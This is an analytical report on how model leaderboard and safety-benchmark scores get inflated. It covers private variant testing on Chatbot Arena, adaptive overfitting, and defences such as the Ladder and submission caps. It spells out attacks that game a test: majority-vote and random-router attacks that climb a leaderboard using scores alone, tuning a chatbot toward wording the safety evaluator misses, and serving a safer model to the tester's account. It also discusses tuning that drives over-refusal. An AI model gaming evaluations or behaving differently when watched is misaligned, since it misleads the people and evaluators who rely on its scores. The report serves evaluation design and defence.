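The later simulation resolves the first objection, but the second still holds. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues estimate a gain of 17.7 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate rises to about 56. Arena's public data does not show which spread is realistic.

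LMArena ran its own simulation with 50 identical variants, starting from real Arena data, and reported a boost of about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The 17.7-point figure comes from an approximation that overestimates the expected maximum for small numbers of variants. The exact value would be about 14, so the two sides nearly agree about identical variants. A lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6% of battles instead of 50%.

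### Real gain or error

The larger estimates come from variants that truly differ. The table below applies the best-of-N formula to 27 variants, the number attributed to Meta, using the standard errors for 1,000 and 3,000 votes.

| Votes per variant | Standard deviation of true scores | Gain in published score | Real gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
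| 3,000 | 20 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 21.9 | 0 | 21.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 29.7 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 45.6 | 35.0 | 10.6 |

A large boost is therefore not evidence of a large error. With 3,000 votes and a standard deviation of 20 points, the best variant gains about 42 points, only about 4 of which are due to luck.

Singh and colleagues call the whole gain selection bias and stress that it persists even with unlimited votes when the variants truly differ. Calling it all bias is misleading for readers who want to know how good a released winner is, because part of the gain is real. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any sizeable boost has to come from a better model. The Decoder reports that LMArena also publicly defended pre-release testing as a way to find the variant that best meets users' expectations.

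This defence is limited because a real gain on Arena means that voters like the answers more, and the variant they like most may be worse at other things. The defence also assumes that the developer releases the winning variant, which Meta did not do with the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick.

Private testing can be unfair even if every published score is accurate. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker developer overtook a stronger one by testing more variants. The stronger developer might have had an even better variant but lacked the votes to identify it. A correct ranking of the two released models could then mislead readers about which developer generally builds better ones.

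### How quickly fresh votes remove the error

LMArena's strongest argument is that Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release. These votes work like a retest on fresh prompts, and LMArena says the error goes to zero as they accumulate.

How quickly the error shrinks after release depends on whether the earlier votes still count. Suppose the winner's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 private votes. If LMArena drops those votes at release, the error disappears at once. If it keeps them and weights all votes equally, 2,000 fresh votes reduce the error only to 6.6 points (11 × 3,000/5,000). Reducing it to one point would take 30,000 fresh votes. Arena's policies do not specify what happens to the earlier votes once a score is no longer provisional.

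A model also receives new votes only while the site keeps showing it to visitors. Under the policy in LMArena (2025), a model had a sampling weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes. After release, the weight fell to 1, or 3 for a model in the top ten. An inflated score could put a model in the top ten, where the higher weight would bring in the votes needed to correct the score. Correction would take longer for a lower-ranked model.

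### Unequal data, sampling and removals

Private variants can also give a developer data. Every battle sends a visitor's prompt to two models, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep the prompts it receives. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. They estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data, OpenAI 20.4%, and 83 open-weight models combined 29.7%.

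To test how much such data could help, they fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The training differed only in the share of examples from Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The table also gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

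| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the result does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself. In their later abstract, Singh and colleagues specify that the gain was on ArenaHard. They had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those of Arena's voters, but a high correlation across ordinary models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters.

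The flat MMLU results are also weak evidence that the model learned only Arena's peculiarities. A model can get better at conversation in general without learning more facts, and MMLU would not detect that improvement. A better check would have used chat prompts from a different source.

Repeated prompts are one way Arena data could give a developer a narrow advantage. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% when close paraphrases were included. Most of each month's prompts were therefore new, though models can also learn from the general mix of topics and styles.

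The researchers also objected to how often the site showed visitors each company's models. On Google's busiest day in their data, one of its private variants appeared in 34% of the battles they collected. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached the same share on another day. The highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4.5's figure comes from only 100 battles, and because picking each company's busiest day tends to overstate its usual rate, especially for companies with many models. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

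LMArena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025. By their count, 80% of proprietary models were retired or nearly inactive, compared with 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. The gap between the groups is small compared with the overall rate.

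Removing models can distort a ranking when the prompts change over time. The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task. One model, D, was weak at the first task and strong at the second. When the second task became more common after D had left, D's score still reflected the old mix and was too low. The remaining models' scores changed too, because they were no longer compared with D on the second task.

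In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also corrected a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. Its own figure was 40.9% because it included models the researchers had left out, such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are free to download.

### Who could test in private

Singh and colleagues described private testing of several variants as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena answered that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules, set out by LMSYS (2024), the university project that launched Arena, provided for anonymous tests and private results. They also let developers withdraw models, so neither private testing nor withdrawal was secret.

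LMArena's rules were less clear about how many variants a developer could test. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several, which suggests that its earlier rules did not include this. It added the statement in May 2025.

LMArena maintains that it treated developers equally, letting any of them submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they build more models. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers knew about private testing, since they found no private variants from academic labs. However, those labs may have had no unreleased models to test during the three-month crawl. Cohere's experience partly supports both sides, because the company had not used private testing before the study but got access when it asked.

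### What would settle the dispute

Both sides accept that developers tested variants in private, that a score chosen for being the highest contains some luck, and that the luck is small when identical variants have thousands of votes. They disagree about how much the real variants differed, whether a true improvement counts as bias, and whether all developers had the same opportunity.

LMArena could resolve the first disagreement by publishing every private variant's score and vote count, including those of variants that developers withdrew. The variance of the measured scores, minus the variance expected from random error, would show how much the variants truly differed. For example, if the measured scores of Meta's 27 variants had a standard deviation of 21 points, with 3,000 votes each, the true standard deviation would be about 20.

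Comparing each winner's private score with its score from fresh votes alone would measure the inflation directly. One model would not be enough, because with 3,000 private votes and 2,000 fresh ones, the difference has a standard error of about 10 points, and an 11-point drop could easily be due to chance. Across 25 independent models, the standard error of the average drop would fall to about 2 points, so a typical inflation of 11 points would be obvious.

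These figures would not show whether access was fair unless LMArena also disclosed which developers asked for private tests, how many it accepted and which it turned away for lack of capacity.

### Arena's rules since the dispute

LMArena kept private testing but changed how it labels the results. In May 2025 it began marking a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. A developer could avoid the label by testing ten variants, even though the highest score among ten identical variants with 3,000 votes each would still be almost 10 points too high on average.

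LMArena introduced a broader rule on September 18, 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Under this rule, LMArena labels any model that was first tested anonymously "preliminary" until it receives "enough" fresh votes, regardless of how many variants were tested.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules in force in October 2026, which keep this label and add checks on the released model.

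| Rule | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several private variants | Allowed, subject to capacity | Allowed, subject to capacity |
| Withdrawal of an unreleased variant | Allowed | Allowed |
| Votes needed for a stable score | 3,000, or fewer if the interval is narrow enough | At least 1,000, typically more |
| Label for scores from private tests | "Provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes, if more than ten variants ran in parallel | "Preliminary" until enough fresh votes, for any number of variants |
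| Written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical | Not required | Required for early release on Arena |
| Minimum period of access after listing | Two weeks on Arena | 30 days |

The written confirmation applies only when a developer makes a model available on Arena before its general release and wants a score immediately. The developer must also publicly promise to release the model elsewhere within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the right one. This rule addresses the kind of switch Meta made with Llama 4 Maverick, but it does not show how many variants a developer tried before choosing one.

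Arena does not let developers stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score when the test ends. A developer that wants to hide a bad result therefore has to test the model before releasing it.

Other changes are smaller. Arena's April 30 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt for tests of public models, but the October version has no such provision. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* directs readers to it. In May 2025, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1, but the 2026 policies mention only a fraction of its data.

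The lower minimum number of votes makes a variant more likely to be selected by luck. With 1,000 votes instead of 3,000, the standard error rises from 6.3 to 11 points, and the expected error for the highest-scoring of ten identical variants rises from about 10 to 17. The preliminary label indicates that a score relies on private tests, but not how many variants the developer tested.

### Safety boards with a fixed test

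LMArena's argument about fresh votes does not apply to a safety leaderboard that gives each model a fixed test. If the published violation rate is too low because the developer picked its luckiest variant, it stays too low until the operator retests the model, since customers' conversations with the chatbot do not change the score.

LMArena's case for choosing the best variant also applies to a developer that releases its safest variant, but with less protection against excessive caution. A test made up only of harmful prompts doesn't penalize needless refusals, which would probably lose votes on Arena.

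Developers gain less of a data advantage from hidden safety tests than from Arena. Arena shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models, while AILuminate's grade reports leave out individual failures. The fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to AILuminate's practice prompts, which come from the same pool as the hidden ones.

Private attempts are also harder for outsiders to find on a safety leaderboard. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because Arena showed them to the public, and anyone could ask a variant who had made it. On a board such as AILuminate, the operator sends the test prompts directly to the developer's system, so outsiders cannot count the attempts unless the operator or the developer discloses the number.

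## Repeated submission with feedback from the scores

Developers can also submit one version of a model, look at its score, change the model and submit again. Each score then influences the next version, whereas a developer that picks the best of ten finished variants uses their scores only once, at the end. With repeated submission, the model may fit the particular prompts in the test better without becoming safer in general. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) calls this adaptive overfitting.

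Adaptive overfitting requires only the scores, so hiding the prompts does not prevent it. This distinguishes it from training on the test questions or on similar prompts, as in the Arena fine-tuning experiment. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrates that models trained on the test questions can earn strong scores on HELM's tests of general ability.

Feedback can make the error in the best score grow much faster. If a developer fixes k variants in advance and tests them on n prompts, the error grows roughly as √(log k / n). If each score can influence later submissions, the error can grow as √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(log k / n) by about 1.4 and √(k/n) by 10.

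### An attack that uses only scores

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple way to climb a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Their example is a competition in which contestants submit answers to yes-or-no questions and see only their overall score. The attacker does the following:

1. Fill in k answer sheets at random and submit them all.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
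3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept sheets give.
4. Submit the result.

Here is a small example with five questions, in which the attacker has kept three sheets.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
| Sheet A | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| Sheet B | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Sheet C | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
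| Majority vote | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 4 |

The sheets make different mistakes, so on most questions two correct sheets outvote the wrong one. Three sheets that each score 60% therefore combine into one that scores 80%. This example is favourable, but combining sheets also raises the score on average when there are many questions and many sheets.

With 4,000 questions, a random sheet scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The sheets that score above 50% average about 50.6%, so each of their answers is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If the attacker submits k sheets and keeps the half or so that score above 50%, the majority vote of those sheets has an expected score of about Φ(√(k/(πn))), where n is the number of questions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When k/n is small, the gain is about 22.5 × √(k/n) percentage points,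 so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the gain.

| Random submissions | Best single sheet | Majority vote | True accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 questions that counted towards the public score and 8,000 that did not. The public score improved steadily, but the final set of answers scored about 50% on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores to five decimal places, as the competition site Kaggle did, offers no protection because the attack tolerates errors of up to 1/√n in each score, or 1.6 percentage points with 4,000 questions.

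### Baidu, Kaggle and ImageNet

ImageNet, an image-recognition contest with a hidden test set, allowed two submissions a week. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, when the limit for that period was about 48. The organisers explained that the extra submissions let the team pick the best of many similar versions and use the test results to choose what to work on next. They asked Baidu to stay out of the contest for 12 months.

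Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). The South China Morning Post reported that the team apologised for what it called a mistake, but that the company later found a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the submission limit, and dismissed the leader. The case shows that a company will break rules for a small lead. The organisers did not estimate how much of Baidu's lead came from the extra submissions, so the case does not show how much overfitting resulted.

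Kaggle's competitions provide better evidence. The site splits each test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, while the private scores determine the winner at the end. If contestants overfit to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little sign of adaptive overfitting, even in competitions with tens of thousands of submissions. Among the highest-scoring entries, any effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. The larger gaps mostly came from competitions with tiny test sets or splits that weren't random. The researchers suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. AILuminate's official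 set is larger than that, but it has only 1,000 prompts for each hazard.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image test, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The drops could come from years of tuning to the old test sets or from slightly harder new images.

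To tell these explanations apart, the researchers compared older and newer models. The newer models' scores fell less, whereas overfitting should have made them fall further, because newer models had probably been tuned more to the old test. On CIFAR-10, a model that scored 90% on the old test would typically score 79% on the new one, while a model that scored 95% would score 88%. The order of the models also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely cause.

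Their result is reassuring about rankings, but less so about fixed pass marks. Careful researchers tried to reproduce the ImageNet test, and models still scored more than ten points lower on the new version. Whether a model meets a safety threshold, such as AILuminate's 0.1% for "Excellent", depends on its absolute score, so a small change in how the operator writes or selects prompts could matter more than adaptive overfitting.

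### Why overfitting was usually mild

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often ignore small changes in their scores. If they build only on models that clearly beat the previous best, most scores have no effect on later submissions, and little information about the test set leaks out.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that similarity between models also limits the overfitting caused by reusing a test set. Similarity likewise reduces the inflation from picking the best of several related variants. The random answer sheets in the majority-vote attack are the opposite extreme, because each has different mistakes.

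A third explanation is that useful models are often simple to describe. A short description leaves little room for details that suit only the test questions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) estimates possible overfitting from the length of the description an expert would need to reproduce a model, assuming the expert knows the field but nothing about results on the test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that do machine-learning research.

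*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through test reuse is harder when there are many classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but a safety evaluator usually gives one of two verdicts, safe or unsafe, so violation rates may lack some of the protection that ImageNet had. The same paper studied automated tuning of model settings and found no harmful overfitting to the validation scores in about 60% of runs.

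### Attacks on language-model tests

Some of these protections may be weaker for language models because developers can automate the search for a better score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes methods that repeatedly adjust a system's instructions and examples using benchmark questions. It warns that the best-scoring configuration's score can exceed what the same tuning procedure would achieve on new data.

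In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) adapted the majority-vote attack to four language-model tests of general ability. They submitted random routers instead of random answers. A router sends each prompt to one of two existing models according to a fixed rule that is effectively a coin toss for each prompt. After thousands of submissions, the attacker combines the successful rules by majority vote into a final router. The attacker doesn't need to see the prompts in advance, so the method could in principle work on a hidden safety test.

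The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier entry was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The table gives the share of 250 trials in which the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on questions held back for checking.

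| Test | False winners with overall records only | False winners with scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-back questions in any trial. The trials were deliberate attacks that used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other tests, far more than a developer could make unnoticed on most leaderboards. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

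Scores by task leak more information because a submission can be the best in more ways. A router that does poorly overall may still set a record on mathematics, and the attacker learns from that too. In the worst case, the number of test questions needed for reliable scores grows only with log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k once the number of criteria is a sufficiently large multiple of log k.

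AILuminate grades twelve hazards separately, so it also gives feedback on many criteria. Its five broad grades reveal much less than exact scores, but a developer whose system is near a grade boundary on a hazard can still learn which changes alter its grade.

### Practising for AILuminate

MLCommons encourages developers to practise and describes its offline practice test as a tool for "iterative in-house alignment". In February 2026 it announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by a coalition including KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The plan includes practice testing "to guide iterative model tuning", official tests, and a risk label that summarises the results for non-specialists.

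Practising on a standard test can reveal weaknesses that developers' own tests miss, and developers can't easily fix unsafe behaviour they haven't found. MLCommons reported that Contextual AI, which builds AI systems for businesses, credited AILuminate with giving it a deeper understanding of its models' strengths and weaknesses. A safety leaderboard should encourage practice that reduces real violations.

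The hidden official prompts also protect against one kind of overfitting, as MLCommons intended. If a developer tunes a chatbot to quirks of the practice prompts, the resulting gains should disappear on the hidden ones.

Gains from exploiting the evaluator's mistakes would carry over to the official test, because it uses the same evaluator as the online practice test. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe replies to 4% of prompts, and the evaluator misses one in five of those replies, so the measured violation rate is 3.2%. After many rounds of tuning, the true rate falls to 3%, but the evaluator now misses half of the unsafe replies because the tuning favoured wording that the evaluator fails to recognise. The measured rate therefore falls by more than half, to 1.5%, although the true rate has fallen by only a quarter.

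The evaluator tends to flag too many replies rather than too few, which should limit this problem but creates another. It may count a careful, useful answer about drugs or self-harm as a violation, so a developer that tunes against these scores has a reason to make its chatbot refuse every request on such topics.

Research on over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, suggests that this is a real danger. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that the over-refusal test OR-Bench found a strong correlation across 32 models between blocking harmful prompts and rejecting harmless ones. This doesn't prove that practising for leaderboards causes over-refusal, since developers have other reasons to make models cautious.

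OR-Bench contains 80,000 prompts that models may wrongly refuse. It also includes harmful prompts to discourage models from answering everything, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains. A safety leaderboard could do the reverse and add harmless prompts that look risky, so that a chatbot couldn't score well by refusing whole topics. FORTRESS, which *BioTIER* describes, pairs harmful prompts with harmless counterparts and scores both. Even these tests can miss inconsistent refusals. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that most over-refusal tests check each prompt separately, so they can't show whether a small change in wording makes a model refuse.

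Making models safer doesn't have to increase over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared ways of training models to respond to harmful requests. Training on explanations of why a request is a problem, without an explicit statement of refusal, reduced false refusals. Across four model families and four additional safety tests, it did not consistently make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Practice scores could reward this improvement if they also covered harmless prompts.

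### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt also proposed a defence, the Ladder, which limits how much the scores reveal. For violation rates, where lower is better, it works like this:

1. Test each new submission on the hidden prompts.
2. If its violation rate is lower than the last published rate by more than a set margin, publish the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, show the last published rate again.

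Suppose the margin is 0.5 percentage points and the published rate is 3.0%. A submission with a rate of 2.8% gets no new score, so the developer sees 3.0% again. A later submission with a rate of 2.4% beats the published rate by more than the margin, and the leaderboard shows 2.5%.

The Ladder weakens the majority-vote attack because random submissions rarely beat the best earlier score. On average, only seven or eight of 1,000 random answer sheets will do so, even if no minimum improvement is required. The attacker therefore has seven or eight useful sheets to combine instead of about 500.

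The Ladder's error is the difference between the published rate and the true rate of the best submission so far. With a suitable margin, this error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the developer uses. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). A randomised version in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the error's dependence on the number of prompts, n, from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4.

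The guarantee is too loose to be much use on a safety leaderboard. With 12,000 prompts, 1,000 submissions and the best choice of margin, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error is below about 15 percentage points. Many chatbots have violation rates far below that. The Ladder did much better in their simulated attack, where its error was no larger than expected from picking the best of k random submissions. When they ran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition through a version that sets its own margin, the ranking barely changed.

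A developer with several accounts can get around part of the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If a developer had 30 accounts, the number linked to Baidu, the leaderboard would need about 30 times as many prompts for the same guarantee. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of for each team, so the organizers don't need to know who owns which account.

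Leaderboards that report many criteria need a stricter minimum-improvement rule. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of at least 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4% of trials when overall scores were reported, but only to 66.8% when scores were reported by task. Larger margins reduced the rate further, but they can also hide real improvements.

The Ladder has another drawback for safety because it tracks a developer's best submission so far. If a developer scores 2.5% and then submits a less safe version for release, the Ladder will still show 2.5%. An operator using the Ladder would need a separate score for the released version.

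### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed another defence, which they call Thresholdout. It compares a model's score on data that the developer can use freely with its score on hidden data, the holdout. On a safety leaderboard, these could be the practice prompts and a hidden set. For each submission, the operator follows these steps:

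1. Calculate the violation rate on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, report the practice rate.
3. If they differ by more, report the hidden rate with random noise added, and deduct one from the developer's budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

With a threshold of one percentage point, if a chatbot had a rate of 2.0% on practice prompts and 2.4% on hidden ones, the operator would usually report 2.0%. The developer already knew that figure, so it would learn only that the two rates are close. If the practice rate were 0.5% instead, the operator would report something like 2.5%. The developer would learn that it had overfitted to the practice prompts, but the noise would hide the exact result.

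Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so there was no pattern to find. A simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed most closely related to the labels, checking them against the holdout. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was within about four percentage points of the true accuracy.

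In theory, the method can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this condition as an important limit, since the number of questions allowed to reveal overfitting grows only with the square of the holdout's size. For a real leaderboard, the constants in the formula are a more immediate obstacle. The formula requires about 55 million holdout examples to guarantee an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence over 100 questions, of which up to ten may reveal overfitting. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with only 10,000 examples. But the experiment's threshold of four percentage points would be too coarse to separate a chatbot with a 1% violation rate from one with 4%.

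An operator can avoid most of this complexity by ranking models on prompts for which it has never reported a score, as *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends for competitions. AILuminate does this the first time a developer takes the official test, because its practice and official prompts are separate, and a cap on submissions would help preserve this protection. Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout can detect a chatbot that exploits the evaluator's mistakes, because every score they compare comes from that evaluator. MLCommons could likewise keep a second evaluator for official tests only, so that developers never tune their models against it.

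## Submission rules that limit selection

The Ladder and Thresholdout control how much developers learn from their scores. Operators can also limit selection with simpler rules about what and how often developers may submit, and what happens to the results. The table compares eight rules that an operator could adopt on its own.

| Rule | What it limits | How a developer could get around it | Main cost |
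|---|---|---|---|
| Register each submission before the test | Unrecorded tries | Choose a variant in-house, then register only that one | Less secrecy before a launch |
| Publish every result | Withheld results | Stay away, or select on an in-house copy of the test | Weaker developers may not take part |
| Show the number of tries | Undisclosed best-of-N | Submit through affiliated companies | Open developers may look worse than secretive ones |
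| Cap the number of tries | Best-of-N and adaptive overfitting | Affiliated companies, or an in-house copy | Fewer real improvements |
| Test the released system and check it later | Choice of version | Recognise the operator's account and give it a safer version | Repeated checks |
| Retest the winner on fresh prompts | Luck in the winning score | Exploit the evaluator's mistakes | New prompts |
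| Let scores expire | Outdated scores | Let a bad score lapse without renewing it | Regular retesting of every system |
| List refusals by name | Unnoticed absences | Avoid meeting the inclusion criteria | Disputes with developers |

### Registration and publication

Before a test begins, a registration rule requires the developer to name the exact system it will submit. The developer then cannot pass off a failed test as an informal trial, and the operator knows how many results to expect.

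Registration does little to limit selection if developers can still withdraw. MLCommons, the association behind AILuminate, also produces MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. MLPerf submitters must register at least eight weeks before the deadline. MLCommons circulates a summary of the results on deadline day, but its sample schedule gives submitters another 19 days to withdraw any of their own. A company can therefore see how it compares with its competitors before deciding whether to withdraw.

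Singh and colleagues proposed five changes to Chatbot Arena: a ban on retracting scores, a limit on private variants, equal removal rates for open and proprietary models, fairer sampling, and a full public list of removed models. Under the ban, Arena would permanently publish the score of every variant, including private ones. If a developer tested ten variants, readers could then see the nine losing scores beside the winning one and correct for the winner's curse.

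A developer could respond by selecting in-house. It could build a copy of Arena from the prompts it has collected, test 27 variants on the copy and submit only the highest scorer. It would not need a copy of AILuminate, because MLCommons supplies practice tests.

This evasion does less harm than private testing on the leaderboard itself, because lucky results on different prompts don't inflate the official score. The public still learns nothing about the losing variants.

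This protection would be weaker if the practice and official tests shared prompts. AILuminate's online practice test uses a random half of what MLCommons calls the full benchmark prompt set, but MLCommons doesn't specify whether that set includes the hidden official prompts. Suppose it does, and a developer has ten variants that all have a true violation rate of 2%. If the developer could take the official test ten times, its best result would be about 0.20 percentage points too low. If it instead chose the best variant on half of the official prompts and took the official test once, the result could still be up to 0.14 points too low. An operator can avoid this by sharing no prompts between the two tests.

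### Counting and capping tries

Showing the number of tries beside each score takes little effort and lets readers allow for best-of-N selection. Singh and colleagues want developers to disclose how many private variants they tested before a launch, including earlier ones. Even an incomplete count would help. If a developer discloses only five of its ten tries, readers will expect selection to have raised the score by 1.16 standard deviations instead of 1.54, so they will still allow for about three-quarters of the effect.

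The count covers only tries on the leaderboard, so a developer that openly reports ten tries may look worse than one that tested fifty variants in-house and reports one.

Singh and colleagues suggest reducing the selection itself by capping each developer at three private variants at a time. The best of three independent variants beats the average by 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27, the number they attributed to Meta, so the cap would cut the gain by a little over half. In the earlier example, where true differences and random error both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the gain in the published score falls from 28.3 points to 12.0. The part due to error falls from 14.1 points to 6.0, but the real improvement falls by the same amount, so customers get a less carefully chosen model.

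A limit on simultaneous tests also allows many tests in a row, so a developer could still test 27 variants in nine batches of three. Elsewhere in their paper, Singh and colleagues propose a cap for each model launch, which would prevent this. They would apply the cap to the developer as a whole, not to each type or size of model, because outsiders cannot check what kind of model is running behind an API.

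A developer can also get around a cap by submitting through affiliated companies. If a developer and three affiliates each submit three variants, they have 12 tries. The best of 12 beats the average by 1.63 standard deviations, about four-fifths of the gain from 27 variants. This is a practical concern, since Baidu used at least 30 accounts on ImageNet. MLPerf's review committee already treats a parent company, its subsidiaries and its affiliates as one organisation when it votes, and an operator could count submissions the same way.

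The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long capped submissions to its tests of face recognition software. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows a developer one submission every four calendar months, unless the plan for a particular test states otherwise. The cap does not seem to have stopped developers from taking part. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported two new entrants and half a dozen returning developers in one 2026 update. But face recognition companies may need a NIST result more than chatbot developers need a safety grade.

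Scale AI goes further and in effect allows each developer one try. By default, it lists a model only if the developer has never had a model tested on the prompts. This rule dates from 2024 and is still on the Scale Labs website. Scale AI's leaderboards now include safety tests such as *PropensityBench*, which measures whether models choose harmful actions when they have both dangerous and safe tools. If the rule applies to *PropensityBench* too, developers cannot use one model's score to tune the next. However, Scale AI must then keep writing new prompts, or the table will fill up with old models.

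ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on reasoning puzzles, tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of feedback, though it doesn't publish a numerical cap on submissions. It bases each score on a single run, which is noisier than an average of several but leaves no choice of which run to report.

AILuminate has a weaker limit. Version 1.0 had no strict cap on evaluations, but Ghosh and colleagues report that developers cannot run the official test on demand and have to ask MLCommons to arrange it. This makes rapid trial and error difficult on the hidden prompts, though developers can still do it on the practice prompts.

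### Checking the released system

A rule that developers must submit the same system they release is meant to prevent the kind of switch Meta made with Llama 4 Maverick. Leaderboard operators can enforce it most easily when they run the software themselves. NIST, for example, tests compiled software libraries that developers send it, but developers of closed chatbots are unlikely to hand over their weights.

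For a chatbot behind an API, the operator can ask for a written confirmation, as Arena does for some early releases, or retest the product after launch. Suppose a chatbot had a violation rate of 2% on 12,000 official prompts, and the developer then released it without a filter, raising the true rate to 5%. A retest with 1,000 prompts would be enough to detect the change, because the difference would be about four times its standard error. The same retest could easily miss a rise to 2.5%, a difference of about one standard error.

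A developer that recognises the operator's account could send prompts from that account to a safer version of the model. The operator should therefore run some checks through ordinary customer accounts, using prompts it is willing to reveal.

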